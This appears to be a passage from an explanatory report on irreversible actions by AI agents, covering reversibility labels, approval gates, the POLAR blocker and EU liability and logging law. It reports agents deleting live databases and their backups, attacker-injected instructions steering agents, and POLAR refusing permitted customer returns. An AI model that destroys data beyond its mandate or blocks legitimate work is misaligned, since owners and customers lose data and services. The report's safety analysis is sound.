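Labels would be valuable if they spared people from approving harmless actions. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, their program would have required approval 1,904 times. A simple rule that only separates reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times, so the classes did not reduce the number of approvals.

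The other runs included hidden instructions from an attacker, for example in an email. In 29 of them, the researchers could identify the action the attacker had caused. Their program would have paused all 29, while the simple rule would have paused 18. The program did better because it treated opening a web page as a possible data leak, since the page's address can contain information. Without that precaution, it also caught 18, and it made four fewer requests than the simple rule in ordinary runs. In these recordings, almost all the benefit came from the rule about web pages rather than from the five classes.

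Nobody answered the approval requests in this test, because the runs were already over. A person might have approved an attack by mistake, and an agent might have found another route after a refusal.

### A reversibility ratio for a whole task

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) uses similar classes to study what happens when a user changes their mind during a task. It classifies actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. Its idempotent actions are those that don't change the outside world, such as reading a file. MCP instead calls an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so deleting a file qualifies even though it changes something.

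The two systems also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi place it in R4 because the recipient may already have read it. Both positions are defensible, but a company that combined labels from both systems without checking the definitions could easily let an agent send messages it shouldn't.

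Zhai and colleagues summarise a task with its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

Suppose an agent can perform ten actions to plan a trip, each with its own tool:

| Class | Actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules, read the calendar | 4 |
| Reversible | Draft an itinerary, a packing list and a budget | 3 |
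| Compensable | Book a hotel, email the itinerary | 2 |
| Irreversible | Make a final payment | 1 |

The ratio is (4 + 3) / 10, or 0.7. If the owner removes the payment tool and pays in person, the ratio rises to 7/9, or about 0.78.

The ratio counts the tools an agent could use, not how often it uses them. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of n steps will contain at least (1 − ρ) × n costly actions on average, which would be three in a ten-step run here. That doesn't follow from their definition, because an agent might search nine times and pay once, or draft documents all day and pay nothing. The ratio also gives a $20 payment the same weight as a $20,000 one. An owner can use it to compare two sets of tools for the same job, but not to measure how much a particular run put at risk.

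They also tested a method that goes back only to the first costly action that conflicts with the user's new wishes. In 1,008 runs of this and several other methods with DeepSeek-V3, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again. A separate copy of the same model scored the results almost equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. But the tools were simulated, so every compensating action had a ready-made label and no real airline could refuse a refund.

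### POLAR: refusing calls without a way back

Kang and colleagues go further with POLAR, a program from October 2026 that refuses risky calls before they run. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it, taking the current state of the database into account. It gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1, and the lowest score counts for the whole sequence:

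φ(sequence) = the lowest φ(step) in the sequence

POLAR gives an exact reversal a score of w, the confidence a person assigned to it. A partial reversal scores w × (1 − loss), where loss covers costs such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible effects and messages to outsiders score 0. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent plans to change a passenger's seat and flight. The agent can change the seat back exactly, so that step scores 1. It can also change the flight back, but for a fee, which gives that step a loss of 0.10. With a confidence of 0.95, the step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The lower score is 0.855, so POLAR allows both changes. If the agent also plans to email the passenger a voucher, the lowest score is 0 and POLAR refuses.

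Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program scored how well each agent completed its tasks. POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, the score of the larger model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

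Refusing actions because they are hard to undo can stop customers from getting what they asked for. In the shop's tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have requested. A customer who wants to return a coat doesn't care whether the shop can reverse the return. Asking for approval, as Waghmare and Sufi do, would be more sensible here.

Even the airline results are poor evidence for POLAR's search. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact reversals by another tool. The airline had none, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The improvement may have come from stopping weak agents from making changes. Kang and colleagues also didn't record which blocked calls would have caused harm, so they can't say how much harm POLAR prevented.

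### Wrong, outdated and incomplete labels

A label can be wrong from the start, as the Git commit label was for merges, or become outdated when a provider changes its API. Railway's `volumeDelete` belonged in R4 until the company added its 48-hour delay, and probably belongs in R3 now, since deleting a volume still takes the app offline. In that case, an old label would only cause unnecessary caution. But if a provider removed such a delay, an agent relying on the old label could destroy data that its owner expected to recover. Each label therefore needs a date and the version of the tool it describes.

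A label also can't show who has already read or copied the data. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a shared spreadsheet at 10:00 and restores the old one at 10:05. The spreadsheet is correct again, but a salesperson may have quoted the wrong price to a customer at 10:03. Waghmare and Sufi's rules have a related gap. Incidental notifications don't affect the class, so moving a meeting might be in R1 even if the calendar service automatically emails the new time to forty guests.

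The best reply to these objections is that people who use agents already make assumptions about recovery, usually without writing them down. To justify an R1 label for his database, Grigorev would have had to name a backup and a restore procedure, and a practice deletion would have shown that the backup disappeared too. Waghmare and Sufi discovered the merge problem in the same way, because their registry named a specific undo command they could try.

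This reply is convincing for a label that comes with an undo procedure, but much less so for an "R1" label without one. A wrong label can be more dangerous than none, because their program treats an unlabelled tool as R4 and asks for approval, while a wrong R1 label removes that request. A cautious owner would leave a tool in R4 until somebody had tested the undo on a copy of the owner's own system, including a case where a colleague had made a later edit, and would repeat the test whenever the tool changed.

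## European Union law: duties to keep logs, report lost data and pay for it

European Union law requires some companies to keep logs, restore lost personal data or pay for data that their products destroy. The main rules are in the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a new Product Liability Directive.

An invented case shows the limits of each law. Fontaine Pianos, a Belgian company with six employees, tunes pianos in people's homes. Its database contains the names, addresses and bookings of 4,200 customers. On Friday 5 March 2027 the owner, Eva Fontaine, asks a coding agent to improve the booking page. At 16:00 the agent deletes the live database and the snapshots stored with it, and she notices at 16:30. The latest independent backup dates from Sunday night and lacks 90 bookings.

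### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the systems and monitor them in use.

The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. The article has no such list for other high-risk systems, so their developers could probably comply without recording the old values needed for a repair.

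Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Data protection law can change this period.

Fontaine's agent is very probably not high-risk under the Act, which uses the term for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Improving a booking page is not one of the listed uses. If she used the agent to rank applicants for a tuner's job, the rules on hiring could apply. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commission's draft guidelines require companies to assess a group of cooperating agents as a whole, so she couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking among several agents.

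The Act's logging duties would not yet apply even to a hiring system in March 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

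These duties would not have restored Fontaine's bookings in any case, because none of the three articles requires a copy of the customer data or a log stored where the agent can't delete it. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but doesn't require them.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents it needs to check their compliance. An order cannot preserve logs that a company has already deleted.

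### What the draft standards would add

The international draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging in more detail, as does the European draft prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the international draft as of December 2025. Under that draft, a system would log its routine operation, the results of automated checks and any interventions by people. After an error, the log would include the error's code and severity, the failed operation, any retries and the steps taken to recover. It would also include the time, the component and, where privacy rules allow, the user's ID.

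Many of these fields suit commands that fail. Fontaine's database carried out a valid command, so there was no error to record. The standard would help her only if the agent's maker also logged successful commands with their arguments, and the draft doesn't require a fixed set of fields. The draft calls for secure backups of logs that companies need for legal purposes, and for rules on who can delete them. Both would help protect the log from the agent.

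*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs don't meet Article 12's requirements when people work with high-risk AI systems. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't capture. The Cost Explorer dispute supports this argument, since a log of commands alone could not have shown what the engineer had delegated to Kiro. But Article 12 is broadly worded, and a court might accept less than the paper's interpretation requires.

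Neither standard was final in mid-2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of the international standard, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

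Companies don't have to follow these standards. But if the EU officially recognises a standard for the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. VDE says prEN 18229-1 is intended to be such a standard.

Companies can prepare by testing whether they can find a particular log. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

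### Deletion as a personal data breach

The GDPR matters much more to Fontaine, because it protects her customers' data whatever software she uses. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. A breach can occur even if no outsider sees the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives accidental deletion as an example in its guidelines on breaches.

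Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include the ability to restore access to personal data "in a timely manner" after an incident, and regular tests of the measures. The article doesn't specify a type of backup, and it allows companies to take costs into account.

Fontaine could argue that a weekly independent copy is reasonable for a piano tuner, though a hospital could hardly argue that it was reasonable there. Her position would be much weaker if she had relied only on the snapshots that the agent deleted. After the losses at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, she would struggle to call that risk unforeseeable. A record of successful restore tests, like the ones Grigorev runs every night, would be good evidence that she took the duty seriously.

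A regulator can impose a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 32 and 33. A company with six employees could expect a far smaller fine, or perhaps only a reprimand.

### The 72-hour notice

Fontaine's company decides why and how to use the customer data, which makes it the controller. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Weekends count, so her deadline is 16:30 on Monday. The notice should describe the breach, its likely consequences and what she has done about it, and give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. She can send the details in stages if she doesn't yet have them all.

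She doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If she restores Sunday's copy by Friday evening and rebuilds the missing bookings from confirmation emails, the worst result might be that a tuner arrives on the wrong day, so she could reasonably decide not to notify. The Board's guidelines treat a ransomware attack similarly if the victim can restore the data promptly and nobody has taken a copy. She would still have to keep an internal record of the breach, its effects and the repair.

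The agent's trace matters to this decision because restoring the backup doesn't remove the risk if the agent sent a copy of the database to an outside service before deleting it. Without a log, Fontaine would have to guess whether the agent only deleted the database.

A clinic that lost its patients' allergy records for a weekend could not use the exception so easily, even if it later restored every entry. If the risk to patients was high, Article 34 would require the clinic to inform them too.

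The rules are more complicated when one company, the processor, handles data for another, the controller. If PocketOS's customers had been rental companies in the EU, they would have been the controllers and PocketOS their processor, so PocketOS would have had to tell them about the loss without undue delay. They could then have sent a first notice to their regulators while Railway was still trying to find a copy of the data.

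It can also be unclear when the 72 hours begin. The Board's guidelines treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If Fontaine sees a broken booking page on Friday but discovers the empty database on Saturday, the period probably starts on Saturday. But if the agent reported the deletion on Friday in a message that she didn't open until Monday, a regulator might ask why nobody had checked the agent's messages.

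### How long to keep logs and backups

Fontaine might want to keep the agent's trace for years in case of a lawsuit, but it may contain customers' names and addresses. The GDPR allows her to keep identifiable data only as long as she needs it for its purpose. The table gives the periods that could affect her.

| Rule | Period | Effect on Fontaine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | None, since her agent isn't high-risk |
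| GDPR, storage limitation | No longer than the purpose requires | Applies to personal data in logs and backups |
| GDPR, reply to an erasure request | One month, with two more for complex or numerous requests | Applies to every customer's request |
| Product Liability Directive, time to sue | Three years after the victim knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible | Could affect how long the agent's maker keeps traces |

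The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. Fontaine could therefore keep the records of the March deletion while she seeks compensation, even if a customer in those records asks for erasure. The exception for legal claims doesn't justify keeping every trace for years in case somebody sues.

A sensible policy would be to keep full traces for a few weeks, keep shorter records without customers' details for longer, and suspend the deletion of anything relevant to an incident after it occurs.

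Immutable backups are harder to reconcile with the GDPR, which has no general exception for them. Fontaine could defend a 30-day lock by explaining its security purpose, restricting access to the copy and repeating erasures after any restore. A ten-year lock on the whole customer database would be very hard to justify, because a copy that old is almost useless for recovering from a deletion.

### When a software maker must pay for lost data

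The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't negligent. The 2024 version explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used online. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied non-commercially.

The directive also counts destroyed or corrupted data as damage, but Fontaine's company can't claim for it. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive concerns damage to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so even a self-employed tuner could not claim for a lost customer list.

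Suppose Eva's brother Luc uses the same agent at home to sort family photos, and it deletes 3,000 of them. He could claim the €700 a recovery firm charges to restore them. If he could download the photos again for free, he would probably have no loss to claim, because that is how the directive's preamble treats data the owner can retrieve at no cost. An automatic backup therefore reduces what the manufacturer owes.

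The preamble excludes data used for professional purposes even if the owner also uses it privately, which is a problem for many freelancers. Tassos, whose D: drive an agent reportedly erased, is a photographer. Under the new rules, someone like him might be able to claim for holiday pictures but not for a portfolio he shows to clients.

Luc would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. An agent that deletes photos when asked to sort them seems a strong example. A warning that the agent can make mistakes wouldn't by itself make a defective product safe. But a court could reduce Luc's compensation if he was partly at fault, and the manufacturer might argue that he was because he had switched off all confirmation prompts and ignored advice to make a backup.

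If the agent runs on another company's model, Luc may be able to sue both companies, because the directive also covers makers of defective components. To hold the model's maker liable, he would need to show that the model itself was defective, which could be hard if the fault lay in how the agent's software used it. The companies can't use their terms of service to exclude or limit their liability to him under the directive.

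### Which products and which national laws

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive continues to cover only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

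None of the 2025 and 2026 deletions described earlier falls under the new rules. It is less certain whether the rules cover an agent released before the cut-off and updated every week since. A substantial modification can count as a new product. A new model with wider powers might be substantial enough, but a small bug fix would not. Luc would need to know which version he was using, so the log should record the version number.

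Luc would sue under his own country's law, because a directive takes effect through national legislation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting that legislation. If his country is late, he generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and he might have a separate claim against the state for the delay.

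### Missing logs as evidence

Luc would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his damage. But the trace that explains the deletion may be on the manufacturer's servers. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask Luc for evidence, such as his settings.

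If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the trace, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The manufacturer can still try to disprove this, for example by showing that Luc typed the deletion command himself. The presumption does not cover the damage, so Luc would still need evidence that the photos existed.

A different presumption can help if the case is too complex for the claimant to prove fully. EUbusiness wrote before the rules were adopted that a claimant facing excessive difficulties might only have to prove that a defect, or its role in the damage, was likely. This could matter for AI agents, since even the manufacturer may be unable to explain why a model chose a command.

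The rules are less clear if the manufacturer deleted the trace after 30 days under its normal policy and Luc sues a year later. The manufacturer can't disclose what it no longer has, and the GDPR may have given it a good reason to delete the trace. A court might judge the deletion differently if Luc had reported the loss on the second day and asked the manufacturer to preserve the trace. Anyone who loses data is therefore better off making that request immediately and in writing.

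For high-risk systems, the AI Act's logging duty can strengthen a claim. A court must presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the directive's preamble applies this to products that lack legally required logging. Luc couldn't use this argument because his photo-sorting agent isn't legally required to keep logs.

### Who would pay for Fontaine's lost bookings

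Fontaine's claim depends mainly on her contracts and on national law. Suppose her staff spend 60 hours rebuilding the bookings, at €30 an hour, and missed appointments cost another €1,200. Her total loss is €3,000. She pays €20 a month for the agent and €30 a month for hosting.

Business software contracts often exclude compensation for lost data and cap other liability at the fees the customer paid over a certain period. If both of her contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, she could recover at most €240 from the agent's maker and €360 from the host, leaving her with €2,400 of the loss. If the contracts also exclude lost data, she may get nothing.

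She would first have to show that one of the companies broke its contract or was negligent. The host may have only carried out a valid command, as Railway did when PocketOS's agent deleted a volume. The agent's maker could blame her settings and the permissions she granted. Some countries restrict such defences. German courts, for example, review standard terms even in contracts between businesses and may reject a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence. But the contract may specify another country's law.

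An owner with the same arrangement as PocketOS would need to check whether Railway's and Cursor's terms exclude liability for data loss, cap liability or require customers to keep backups. If the owner bought access to Anthropic's model only through Cursor, they might have no contract with Anthropic. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some claims, so such an owner depends on ordinary national rules.

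The table shows how the possible claims differ for the people in the invented case.

| Who lost something | Product Liability Directive | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fontaine's company | No | Against the agent's maker or host, subject to contract terms |
| A customer whose tuner didn't come | No, because the company used the data professionally | Against Fontaine, for the missed service or for damage from a breach of the GDPR |
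| Luc, whose photos disappeared | Yes, if the agent was defective | Against the agent's maker, under consumer law |

A customer could claim compensation under the GDPR only for actual damage, because the EU's highest court decided in 2023 that an infringement alone isn't enough. A customer who spent an afternoon waiting for a tuner would probably receive little. Fontaine is therefore likely to bear most of the €3,000 herself, even if the agent made the mistake. A company in her position would do much better to spend money on a daily independent backup than on a lawsuit.

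### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. All 50 states have breach notification laws, but these mostly apply when someone accesses or acquires personal data without permission. An American company in Fontaine's position would often have no duty to notify anyone if an agent deleted its database and nobody obtained a copy. Some sectors have stricter rules. Federal health privacy rules, for example, require many healthcare organisations to have a data backup plan and keep retrievable exact copies of electronic health information.

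Product liability is mostly state law. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and many don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a company that loses its database usually has to rely on its contract. Courts often enforce liability caps between businesses, though state laws differ on matters such as gross negligence. Luc's claim would also be less certain under state law, because he couldn't rely on a statute that explicitly recognises deleted photos as damage.

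Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to agents. Crane wrote during the PocketOS emergency that he had contacted lawyers, but Railway recovered his data within about two days, which removed most of the loss he could have sued over.
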